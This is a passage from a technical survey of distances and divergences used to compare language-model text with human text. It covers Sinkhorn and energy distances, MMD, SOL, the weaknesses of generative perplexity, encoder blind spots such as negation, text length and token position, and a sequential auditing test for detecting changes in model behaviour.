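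*Stability and Sample Complexity of Divergence Regularized Optimal Transport* (2022) lists two benefits of smoothing besides speed: the transport plan changes less when the data change slightly, and finite samples give better estimates. In *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018), the error with n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension, but the constant grows as the amount of smoothing, ε, shrinks. For small ε, the bound in *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* is of order ε^(−⌊d/2⌋) · n^(−1/2), where d is the dimension. In ten dimensions, cutting ε to a tenth therefore multiplies the bound by 100,000. Estimation is easy only when ε is large, and then the result is no longer close to the Wasserstein distance.

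The blur also gives identical samples a positive distance. If both samples have half their texts at 0 and half at 1, the true cost is zero, but random pairing moves half the probability over a distance of 1 and costs 0.5. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) corrects for this by subtracting the cost of matching each sample with itself:

2W_ε(P, Q) − W_ε(P, P) − W_ε(Q, Q),

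where W_ε is the transport cost of the smoothed plan. The corrected value is zero for identical samples and approaches twice the ordinary transport cost as ε vanishes.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used the uncorrected version with W₂ in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They had a small Qwen model continue the openings of human biographies and compared the embeddings of its continuations with those of the human ones. The distance was lowest at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. (Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens.) They also measured the distance from each set of continuations to the openings. At low temperatures the model's continuations were closer to the openings than the human ones were, and at 1.2 they were farther away when the opening was long.

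They then retrained the model repeatedly on its own biographies, written at temperature 0.9, which they chose as the best compromise between similarity to human text and variety of vocabulary. After five rounds, perplexity on the training text had improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but a measure of how unequally the model recognised men's and women's professions had risen from 13.2 to 19.4, even though the process started from text relatively close to human writing.

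### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

With a very large ε, the Sinkhorn plan becomes random pairing. If the cost is plain distance, the corrected formula then turns into the energy distance:

2 · average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖,

where x and x′ are human texts and y and y′ are model texts, all drawn independently. For the six texts on the line, it is 42/9 − 12/9 − 20/9 = 10/9. No plan has to be found, so the cost is just that of computing the distances between all pairs.

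Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a similarity function k, the kernel:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. MMD and W₁ both equal the largest gap between a function's averages over the two samples. For MMD, the function must come from a family of smooth functions determined by the kernel, so MMD's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

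The characteristic failure of MMD comes from its bandwidth, h. Suppose all human texts lie at one point and all model texts at another. With h = 1, MMD² is 0.79 when the points are 1 unit apart, 1.98 at 3 units and 2.00 at 10 units. It stops growing once the points are more than a few bandwidths apart, much as MAUVE stops falling once the samples share no clusters. A very large h avoids this but makes all texts look alike. The energy distance has no bandwidth and keeps growing, to 2, 6 and 20 in the same three cases.

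Energy distance has a different weakness, which matters more for safety. In the earlier example, people produce a disaster one time in a million and a model produces it one time in a thousand. Suppose that all ordinary texts lie at one point and the disaster lies one unit away.

| Distance | All texts move by one unit | The disaster becomes 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1 | 0.001 |
| W₂ | 1 | 0.032 |
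| Energy distance | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Square root of energy distance | 1.4 | 0.0014 |

Energy distance depends on the square of the probability that moves, so it is almost zero for small shifts. W₂ responds most because it squares the distance moved, which gives extra weight to long moves. None of these distances measures the ratio of the two probabilities. They would give the same result if the disaster went from 10% of texts to 10.1%, whereas chi-squared divergence would fall from 1.0 to about 0.00001. A transport distance can detect a disaster above the sampling noise only if the disaster lies very far from ordinary text.

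### SOL: slicing clouds of tokens

The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces transport to one dimension, where it is easy to compute. It projects all embeddings onto a random direction, sorts the resulting numbers, computes the squared W₂, and averages the result over many directions. Each direction takes time proportional to n log n. However, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared length of a difference, so a difference confined to a few directions barely shows in most slices. Multiplying the result by d restores the scale but also enlarges the noise.

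Kornhardt and colleagues built SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) on this idea in 2026. Instead of reducing a text to one vector, SOL keeps the vectors of all tokens, so each text becomes a cloud of points and each sample becomes a collection of clouds. Comparing two collections exactly would require one transport problem for every pair of clouds and another on top. SOL avoids this by slicing twice:

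1. Run every text through a fixed language model and keep the final-layer vector at each token, up to 1,024 tokens.
2. Draw a random direction and project every cloud onto it, so that each text becomes a list of numbers. Sort the list and summarise it as 64 averages, from the lowest numbers to the highest.
3. Draw 64 random weights that vary smoothly along the list, and take the weighted average of the 64 values. Each text is now a single number.
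4. Sort the numbers for the human texts and for the model texts, pair them in order, and average the squared gaps.
5. Repeat for every combination of 1,024 directions and 1,024 sets of weights. Average the results, multiply by the number of coordinates and take the square root.

The random weights in step 3 distinguish SOL from averaging the token vectors. Suppose two texts have three tokens each, which project to 1, 2 and 4 in one text and 2, 2 and 3 in the other. Both lists have a mean of 7/3, so equal weights can't separate them. Weights of −1, 0 and 1 give averages of 1 and 1/3, which differ because the first list is more spread out.

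This makes SOL more sensitive to word order. Kornhardt and colleagues altered human texts in ten ways and divided each distance by the human-human baseline. Shuffling selected words raised SOL to 15.8 times its baseline, compared with 10.7 times for the version that averages token vectors. SOL responded more strongly than that version to every alteration except a mixture of duplicated and deleted material.

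SOL is fast to compute once the texts have been embedded. On one graphics card, computing the embeddings for GPT-2 Large took 71 seconds, and comparing 5,000 texts per side took about one second. The proven bound on SOL's sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/4) whatever the dimension, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts. In theory, SOL is zero only if the two samples are identical, provided that the encoder gives different texts different vectors. With the finite number of slices used in practice, this is not guaranteed.

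Kornhardt and colleagues used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that reads a text in both directions, as the encoder for their main comparison. They used 8,192 directions and 8,192 sets of weights. The generators wrote web text from scratch.

| Source of 5,000 texts | SOL distance from real web text |
|---|---|
| Other real web text | 2.07 |
| Best diffusion model tested | 18.97 |
| Autoregressive model (writes token by token) | 22.2 |
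| MDLM, an earlier diffusion model | 36.4 |
| A diffusion-type model limited to two steps | 71.1 |

The autoregressive model's text is almost 11 times as far from real text as other real text is. MAUVE has much less range for distinguishing text near the human end of its scale. But the distances are meaningful only within one encoder. With GPT-2 Large, the same model scores 1.06 against a baseline of 0.20, a ratio of about five.

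SOL also increases when a model leaves out something that people write. In a test on news articles, the reference sample was half world news and half sport. SOL rose steadily as sports articles were removed from the other sample, and also as business and science articles were added to it. Like MAUVE, it therefore penalises a model for avoiding a topic, even a harmful one.

### SOL and the human judges

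Kornhardt and colleagues repeated MAUVE's comparison with the 2021 human judgments and also tested SOL. The table gives the worst-case rank correlation with judgments of how human the texts seemed.

| Encoder | MAUVE, 1,024 tokens | SOL, 1,024 tokens | MAUVE, 256 tokens | SOL, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.952 |
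| Dream-7B | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.976 |

SOL is ahead in every row. But with only eight settings to rank, moving a single setting by two places can change the correlation by as much as SOL's lead with Dream-7B at 1,024 tokens (0.952 to 0.881). The analysis also dropped nearly half of the crowd workers' responses for being too quick. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream-7B partly because it did best on this test, so its figures are probably somewhat inflated.

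The comparison also doesn't show that transport beats clustering, because SOL differed from MAUVE in two ways. It used transport instead of clustering, and it used the vectors of all tokens instead of only the last. In earlier tests by Pillutla and colleagues, plain transport between single vectors did slightly worse than MAUVE, so SOL's advantage may come mostly from keeping more of each text.

### Why generative perplexity fails

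Generative perplexity is still the standard score for diffusion language models, whose exact text probabilities usually can't be computed. Like any measure that scores texts separately and averages the results, it rewards a model for repeating its best-scoring text, because the average can't be better than that text's score. Franca and Tong point out that the same is true when a language model judges texts one at a time.

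Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 real web texts with copies of one text. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, as in the copying test by Jiang and colleagues. Researchers often report token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within each text, to guard against repetition. It stayed at about 5.44 nats throughout because the copied text was ordinary prose. SOL, which compares whole samples, rose sharply.

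The word-cycling program from Franca and Tong produces nonsense, yet its generative perplexity of 19.6 was lower than that of the trained model Plaid. It also passes the token-entropy check, with 5.93 nats against 5.48 for real text. Its MAUVE score was 0.004, compared with 0.896 for Plaid, and its energy distance from real text was 28.6, compared with 0.43 for Plaid. Shorter cycles, with token entropies typical of trained models, lowered generative perplexity to between 4.73 and 7.14, far below the 17.1 of real text.

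Franca and Tong also tried dividing the score by a term that reflects how much the token at each position varies from text to text. This removes the reward for writing the same text every time. But a program that draws 512 common tokens at random and repeats them in the same order got a better adjusted score than any trained diffusion model.

Ordinary tuning can cause the same problem without any intention to cheat. When Kornhardt and colleagues lowered the temperature of MDLM from 1.0 to 0.7, generative perplexity improved from 59.2 to 7.3, but the SOL distance from real text grew from 36.3 to 54.3. Generative perplexity also depends on the scoring model. When GPT-2 Large is the scorer, its own text gets a perplexity of 7.5, while text from the bigger GPT-2 XL gets 8.5.

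Generative perplexity carries some information about fluency. Across the twelve trained generators that Franca and Tong tested, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ratings from Nemotron, a large language model used as a judge. Nemotron's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with those of nine human raters, who saw only the first 35 words of each text. However, a generator can write fluently while producing almost the same text every time.

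### How far the distances agree

On web text, MAUVE and the energy distance placed all four of Franca and Tong's nonsense programs far behind every trained model. But on each of the Fréchet distance and MMD, at least one of the programs came out closer to real text than CoBit-M, the trained model that did worst. The distances also rank the better trained models differently. In Franca and Tong's main benchmark, four different generators came first on at least one distance. The rank correlations among MAUVE, Fréchet distance, energy distance and a comparison of the gradients that texts produce in GPT-2 ranged from 0.36 to 0.95.

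Much of this disagreement arises because the distances were applied to different representations of the text. In that benchmark, the energy distance used handcrafted features of entities and discourse, and the MMD used short character sequences, while MAUVE and the Fréchet distance used GPT-2 embeddings. In a separate test, Franca and Tong applied MAUVE, Fréchet distance, energy distance and MMD to the same embeddings, and repeated this for five encoders. Within each encoder, the rank correlations between the distances ranged from 0.922 to 0.997. These correlations may be somewhat inflated because the ranking included the nonsense programs, whose extreme scores make agreement easier.

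Changing the encoder had a larger effect and moved one trained model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth. SOL also depends on the encoder. The diffusion model LDDM-U was closer to real text than the autoregressive model when Kornhardt and colleagues used GPT-2 Large or OLMo 2 as the encoder, but farther away when they used Dream-7B.

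## What the embeddings register and what they miss

Every distance between embeddings inherits the errors of its encoder. If the encoder places a dangerous text next to a harmless one, the distance between them will be small despite that difference.

Most tests of encoders use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, it is tied to ordinary distance:

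‖x − y‖² = 2 · (1 − cosine similarity).

A cosine similarity of 0.96 therefore means a distance of 0.28, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors.

### From tokens to one vector

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes one vector per token. Pooling combines these into a single vector for the whole text.

MAUVE keeps only the last token's vector by default. In GPT-2, each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the last vector is the only one that can reflect the whole text. But GPT-2 learned its vectors by predicting the next token, which usually depends most on recent words.

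Mean pooling averages a text's token vectors. The average keeps the centre of those vectors but drops their spread (*Why Mean Pooling Works*, 2026). Averaging also dilutes local changes. In a 500-token reply, changing one token's vector moves the average by 1/500 of that change, not counting any resulting changes in the other vectors.

Contrastive training changes the network itself. Developers give it an anchor text A, a text P that should lie close to A, and other texts that should lie farther away. Training then minimises

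−log( exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ),

where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over P and all the other texts D. The constant τ is small, often about 0.05, so that small differences in similarity matter. The loss falls as P moves towards A and the others move away. Such an encoder learns to ignore whatever varies within its matching pairs. If the pairs are questions and relevant web pages, for example, it has little reason to separate a correct page from an incorrect one on the same topic.

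### Where in a text a change falls

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the position of an error matters. The researchers compared 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each with 1,000 others, then replaced ten consecutive tokens in every paragraph of one set with random tokens. The table gives the MAUVE scores.

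| Position of the random tokens | GPT-2 Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, the same damage barely changes the score when it is at the start of a text but lowers it almost to its minimum when it is at the end. He et al. found that GPT-2 attends mostly to recent tokens, whereas RoBERTa attends to particular tokens wherever they are. Kornhardt et al. reproduced the weak response to damage at the start and found that SOL, which uses every token's vector, detects it.

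A reply that gives dangerous instructions and then ends with a polite sentence could therefore have a GPT-2 embedding close to a harmless reply's. Using RoBERTa removes this gap, but its scores are already so low with ten bad tokens that they can't fall much further for anything worse. Mean pooling has the same problem, as the earlier test with inserted markers showed.

Encoders built for search are more sensitive to changes at the start of a text than at the end. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them. Changes at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end.

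### What the clusters respond to

Pimentel and colleagues altered human texts to find which properties affect cluster distances. They used 2,500 web articles as the reference sample and altered another 2,500, one way at a time. For comparison, they measured 2,500 texts by GPT-2 XL.

| Alteration to the human texts | Effect on the cluster distances |
|---|---|
| Remove every "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
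| Cut each text to a third of its length | Larger than removing articles |
| Exchange the first halves of texts with one another | A noticeable increase |
| Shuffle all the words in each text | A very large increase |
| Remove all stop words (common words such as "that" and "so") | A very large increase |

The text without articles was closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's text was on every cluster distance, although a reader would notice the missing articles within a sentence. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may be an advantage when judging good models, which rarely make grammatical mistakes, but that it could also be used to game the score. The last row doesn't show whether the distances would detect a single missing "not", because removing all stop words, including "not", changes a large part of each text.

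The clusters respond to some kinds of incoherence, as the exchange of first halves shows, but not to all. He and colleagues list switching sentences within a text as one of MAUVE's blind spots, with both GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings.

Pimentel and colleagues also tested whether clusters could be used to predict the sentiment of Yelp reviews, which of 46 writers wrote a HuffPost article, and the topic of posts from 20 online newsgroups. They labelled each cluster with the most common category among its training texts, then used the labels to classify new texts. When there were enough of them, clusters learned from general web text predicted sentiment. They did not predict author or topic with reasonable accuracy, but clusters learned from the HuffPost articles or the newsgroup posts themselves did.

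The embeddings contained information about author and topic, but clusters learned on other data grouped the texts by other features. K-means sets its boundaries by the main variation in the pooled sample, so a rare but dangerous behavior is unlikely to get its own cluster.

### Opposite meanings in similar words

Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. In the bath-stain example, "Use bleach, and never add ammonia" and "Use bleach, and then add ammonia" share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71. A safe paraphrase such as "Clean it with a chlorine product but keep ammonia away" shares one of fifteen distinct words with the first reply, an overlap of 0.07. An encoder that mainly tracks wording will place the dangerous reply closer to the first reply than the safe paraphrase is.

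*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found this problem in working software. The program compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.9608.

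None of the 56 harmful rewrites fell below the threshold, since their lowest similarity was 0.832. A better threshold would not have helped much, because the program also had to accept 15 faithful rewrites, whose similarities ranged from 0.869 to 0.993. Even the threshold that best fitted the test data gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and faithful rewrites) of only 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

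Frias argues that such tests also make encoders look worse at handling negation than they are, because wording and meaning change together. To separate the two, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 original statements. Two kept the original decision and two reversed it. In each pair, one variant stayed close to the original wording and the other did not. Frias measured AUROC, the probability that a variant with the same decision scores higher than one with the opposite decision. AUROC is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0.5 for chance.

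| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals in similar words against agreements in different words | Exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, at most 0.04 in the rest |
| Same decision against opposite decision, with word overlap matched | 0.44 to 0.815 across nine encoder set-ups |
| Two best set-ups, reversals against paraphrases that were equally close in wording | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Some encoders therefore register a reversal, but the audited program's encoder performed at chance on the matched test. The samples are small, at ten pairs per combination, and there was only one annotator, but the difference between the first two rows is large.

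The unmatched comparison is still more realistic for measuring the distance between human and model text, because nobody matches the wording of the two samples. A better encoder is not enough for this comparison. When Frias replaced the program's encoder with one of the two best, balanced accuracy on separately written rewrites was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing.

The distinction between matched and unmatched wording helps explain why studies of negation seem to disagree. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about polar bear DNA with a paraphrase and with a negated version, and most general-purpose encoders fail to place the paraphrase clearly closer to the original. In *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), negation was the easiest of four changes to detect. That test measures which of two nearly identical English sentences is closer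 to a sentence in another language, so neither English sentence has much of an advantage in wording.

Michail and colleagues made the changes by turning each English sentence into a graph of its meaning, editing the graph and generating a new sentence from it. Besides negating sentences, they swapped who did what to whom, replaced words with their antonyms, and made words more general ("penguin" to "bird"). These three changes were about equally hard, and all were harder than negation. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs with one edited sentence than on single sentences. The 14 encoders all had fewer than 600 million parameters, and the averages include many languages with little training data, so larger encoders working only in English may do better.

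Training can reduce the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes an encoder retrained on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model. Rewrites that weaken an instruction need attention as well as those that reverse it. Frias found that, among the 56 harmful rewrites, similarity scores did worst on those that changed "must" to "should" or changed quantities, and handled plain negation better.

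### Facts and numbers against style

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested whether embedding similarity depends more on factual accuracy or on style. A language model wrote two versions of each source text. One kept every fact but was longer and in a different style. The other was a near-copy with one error, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium" in a physics abstract. The table gives each version's average cosine similarity to the original over 8,327 test cases, before and after Adeola trained a small encoder of 80 million parameters to rank the faithful version above the near-copy.

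| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Near-copy with an error | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Cases in which the faithful rewrite was closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

Before training, a model that changed one fact in every text would have measured as closer to human text than a model that kept all the facts but wrote in its own style. After training, the texts that kept the facts were closer on average, but the near-copy with one changed fact was still closer in about 71% of cases. Training shifted the distances in the right direction in 98.5% of cases, but usually not far enough to reverse the order.

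Length explains part of the first column, since the faithful rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. The near-copy's lead was 0.119 in the least expanded quarter of rewrites and 0.217 in the most expanded quarter. Even in the least expanded quarter, many rewrites were about three times as long as the original, so the test can't isolate the effect of style. The retraining also made the embeddings less useful on a separate test. A classifier using them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither fell from 71% accuracy to 53%.

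Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 encoders could match questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the correct one of two answers, for example an investor with a 20% stake rather than one with a 5% stake. There were 18 sets of 1,000 questions, each with numbers in a different format. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and the older type averaged 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8, while the average on four-digit integers was no better than chance.

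This test is harder than detecting a changed number, because the encoder must place a question closer to a number that satisfies it than to one that doesn't. An encoder could place 5% and 20% far apart and still fail. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an embedding distance would register a tenfold change in a dose. The poor scores for changed quantities in Frias's audit are more direct evidence, but they come from far fewer texts.

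### Length

Embeddings can also differ when the content hasn't changed. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to various lengths and measured the average cosine similarity between different comments.

| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, mean pooling | 0.904 | 0.968 |
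| BGE, contrastively trained | 0.452 | 0.612 |

With a third encoder, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. BGE and mpnet are both sentence encoders, so contrastive training alone doesn't remove the effect.

The effect of length was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu reported that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022, relative to comments by liberal users. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of similar length from any user and any month, which kept only the pattern of lengths. These substitutes reproduced 81% of the reported difference.

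*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding of long texts to pooling over content that changes within a text, rather than to length itself. Its experiments lengthen texts by repeating the same sentence, joining neighbouring sentences, or joining random ones. Cutting comments short can't separate the two explanations, because a longer excerpt usually contains more ideas as well as more words.

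A chat model's answers may have a large embedding distance from people's answers only because they are longer. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts within groups of similar length and averaging the results. A common alternative is to subtract the average vector from each embedding and rescale the result to unit length, but this can introduce errors. They found that it reversed a real effect in a well-known experiment on writing with AI help.

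### Whether cosine similarity means anything

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to doubt cosine similarity as a measure. It studies recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the user's vector and the item's vector coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results (the dot product). Training determines these dot products, but it may not determine the scale of each coordinate.

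Some recommendation models make predictions from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If two items in such a model have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but the item vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training these models allows any such scaling. In one case, a permitted scaling makes every item's similarity to every other item exactly zero. A second common method fixes the scaling, but the resulting similarities are not guaranteed to reflect meaning. The proofs cover only linear models, and Steck and colleagues conjecture that deep networks have similar problems.

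*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training is at fault. If training keeps every vector at length 1, as contrastive methods usually do, stretching one coordinate would change some of those lengths, provided the vectors point in enough different directions. Steck and colleagues had already proposed training on cosine similarity to fix the problem, so the two sides mostly disagree about how general the warning should be. Bouhsine also concedes that rescaling vectors after training does not fix it.

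MAUVE does this with GPT-2's vectors, which GPT-2 learned through dot products, so the warning plausibly applies to it. The problem is limited because both samples pass through the same encoder, and identical distributions still get a distance of zero. But the weight that the distance gives to one kind of difference relative to another lacks a justification. Contrastive training determines the scaling, but it can still produce the wrong weights. The encoder that gave "withhold" and "administer" a similarity of 0.96, for example, was contrastively trained.

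### Distance and detector failure

Embeddings contain information that distinguishes human text from model text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained simple classifiers on sentence embeddings of answers by people and by language models. One classifier, trained to recognise answers by Llama 2 13B, reached an AUROC of 0.992 on that model. Classifiers tested on a different model from the one they were trained on reached between 0.818 and 0.941.

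They also tested whether the distance between embeddings predicts when a detector will fail. They trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then applied them to answers by five other models, with 200 answers per model in each of two collections. They measured how far each model's embeddings lay from ChatGPT's, treating both sets as Gaussian, and how much each detector's AUROC fell. If distance predicted failure, the rank correlation between distance and the fall in AUROC would be positive.

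| Distance from ChatGPT's text | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| W₂ | −0.37 (p = 0.070) | −0.32 (p = 0.117) |
| KL divergence | −0.30 (p = 0.148) | −0.44 (p = 0.027) |

All four correlations have the wrong sign, and only one is significant at the 5% level. The Fréchet distance gave the same correlations as W₂, as it must when both sets are treated as Gaussian.

The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. They match a calculation that treats the 25 combinations of detector and model as independent, but there are only five models and so only five distances. In the first collection, the correlation for the BERT detector alone is −0.8. The DeBERTa detector shows the opposite trend across the four models with published figures, with its AUROC changing less favourably as distance grew.

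The distances are also measured from ChatGPT's text rather than from human text. A model could write much like ChatGPT and still be closer to people than ChatGPT is, which would make it harder to detect. So although the prediction failed in this benchmark, the sample was small, and distance from human text might have predicted better. The best evidence that embedding distances predict anything is still that they match human judgments of the quality of GPT-2's prose.

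### Checks before relying on a distance

Anyone who uses an embedding distance can test it with ordinary human text and a few hours of computing.

Comparisons should use several encoders that differ in training and pooling, for example GPT-2 with the last token, RoBERTa, and a contrastively trained sentence encoder. Raw values are not comparable between encoders. In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. Comparisons should therefore use rankings, or distances divided by each encoder's baseline. If the ranking of two models changes with the encoder, as it did for some of the diffusion models in the previous section, we can't tell from the distance which is closer to people. Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share an error. For example, all nine of Frias's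 set-ups separated similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.975.

To test an embedding distance, the user alters a fixed share of a human sample in a way that matters, such as reversing a safety instruction or multiplying a dose by ten, and measures how the distance changes. The alterations should appear at the start, middle and end of texts. The test also needs a control, such as the simple one in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), which compares inserting "not" with an equally small insertion that leaves the meaning alone. The distance should change more when "not" is inserted.

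The signal can be faint. Two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9608 are 0.28 apart, so changing 1% of texts by that much can alter W₁ by at most 0.0028. Someone other than the person who tuned the method should write the test changes. One of Frias's attempted repairs had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the texts used to check it during development, but 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session.

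The comparison needs a human-human baseline with the same sample size and settings. A planted change is detectable only if it pushes the distance beyond the range found in repeated human-human comparisons. If the model's texts differ in length from the human ones, Liu and Shu's substitution test suggests a second baseline, in which one of the two human samples matches the length distribution of the model's texts. The distance between those samples is what length alone would produce.

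## Divergences between the outputs of behavioural classifiers

A behavioural classifier labels or scores each text for one behaviour, such as toxicity or refusal. The distance depends only on those labels or scores, so the evaluator chooses which differences between texts count, whereas the encoder determines this in an embedding distance.

The four replies about the bath stain show the advantage. Suppose a classifier flags every reply that tells the reader to mix bleach with ammonia.

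| Source | Share flagged | Total variation from people | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless model | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Cautious model | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Rephrasing model | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

When measured over the classifier's labels, the careless model is by far the farthest from people, and the rephrasing model's distance is zero. The careless model's distance is 0.60 nats over the labels, close to its 0.64 nats over the four texts, because the classifier separates the two replies that the clusters merged.

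### Comparing labels and scores

The earlier formulas apply to labels, with label frequencies in place of text probabilities. If a share pᵢ of human texts and a share qᵢ of model texts get label i, total variation is ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ| and KL(Q‖P) is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ). With only two labels, total variation is the absolute difference between the shares of human and model texts that get either one of the labels.

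Many classifiers give a score instead, for example a toxicity between 0 and 1. The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance compares whole score distributions:

W₁ = ∫ |F_P(s) − F_Q(s)| ds,

where F(s) is the share of texts that score s or less. W₁ is at least as large as the difference between the average scores, and it can be positive when the averages are equal. This matters when the danger lies in the extremes. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a normal and a Poisson distribution that both have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, about 16% of the normal distribution is unsafe and none of the Poisson.

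Nonaka and Perry's *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) used W₁ in this way to compare about 250 science-fiction stories from each of four models with 168 human ones. A sentiment classifier rated short passages as positive or negative, and a program turned the ratings into friendly (+1) or hostile (−1) links between characters who appeared together. The average link was −0.06 in the human stories and between 0.24 and 0.66 in the models' stories, so W₁ was at least 0.30 for every model. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly older, out-of-copyright works, so their age may explain part of the gap.

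### A test that bets on a difference

An evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a difference is larger than sampling noise. Richter and colleagues built one for checking whether a model's behaviour has changed, for instance after fine-tuning. It needs only the models' replies:

1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the changed model, and score both replies with the classifier. Call the scores b and b′.
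2. Use a small neural network φ, trained on earlier pairs of scores, to turn each score into a number between −½ and ½. The betting score is S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the amount of change that the evaluator tolerates.
3. Multiply the "wealth", which starts at 1, by S.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, conclude that the behaviour has changed by more than ε. Here α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm, so α = 0.05 sets the threshold at 20.
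5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the pairs so far, so that it would have earned as much as possible on them, and go on to the next prompt.

If ε is zero and nothing has changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, and each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the probability of a false alarm above α. Repeating an ordinary test as data arrive does not give this guarantee. When Richter and colleagues repeated a standard test on unchanged models, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models, while their own test did so in at most 1 of 24 runs for any model.

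The test measures distance as the largest gap between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) over all functions φ the network can represent. The dual definition of W₁ has the same form but allows a different set of functions. If the distance is at most ε, a bet multiplies the wealth on average by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1.

Suppose the baseline model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and the changed model to 3%, independently of each other, and a perfect classifier flags the harmful replies. Let φ be 0.25 for a harmless reply and −0.25 for a harmful one. The wealth then grows by half when only the changed model's reply is harmful (2.97% of prompts) and halves when only the baseline's is (0.97%). Its natural logarithm rises by an average of 0.0053 per prompt, so it takes about 560 prompts to reach 20. In practice φ also has to be learned, which takes more prompts.

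### The toxicity and translation experiments

To create known changes, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and kept ten versions of each. The models continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic language, and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. With ε at zero, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of 48 runs, each using up to 2,000 samples. It detected the more altered versions sooner. When both sets of texts came from the same unaltered model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples.

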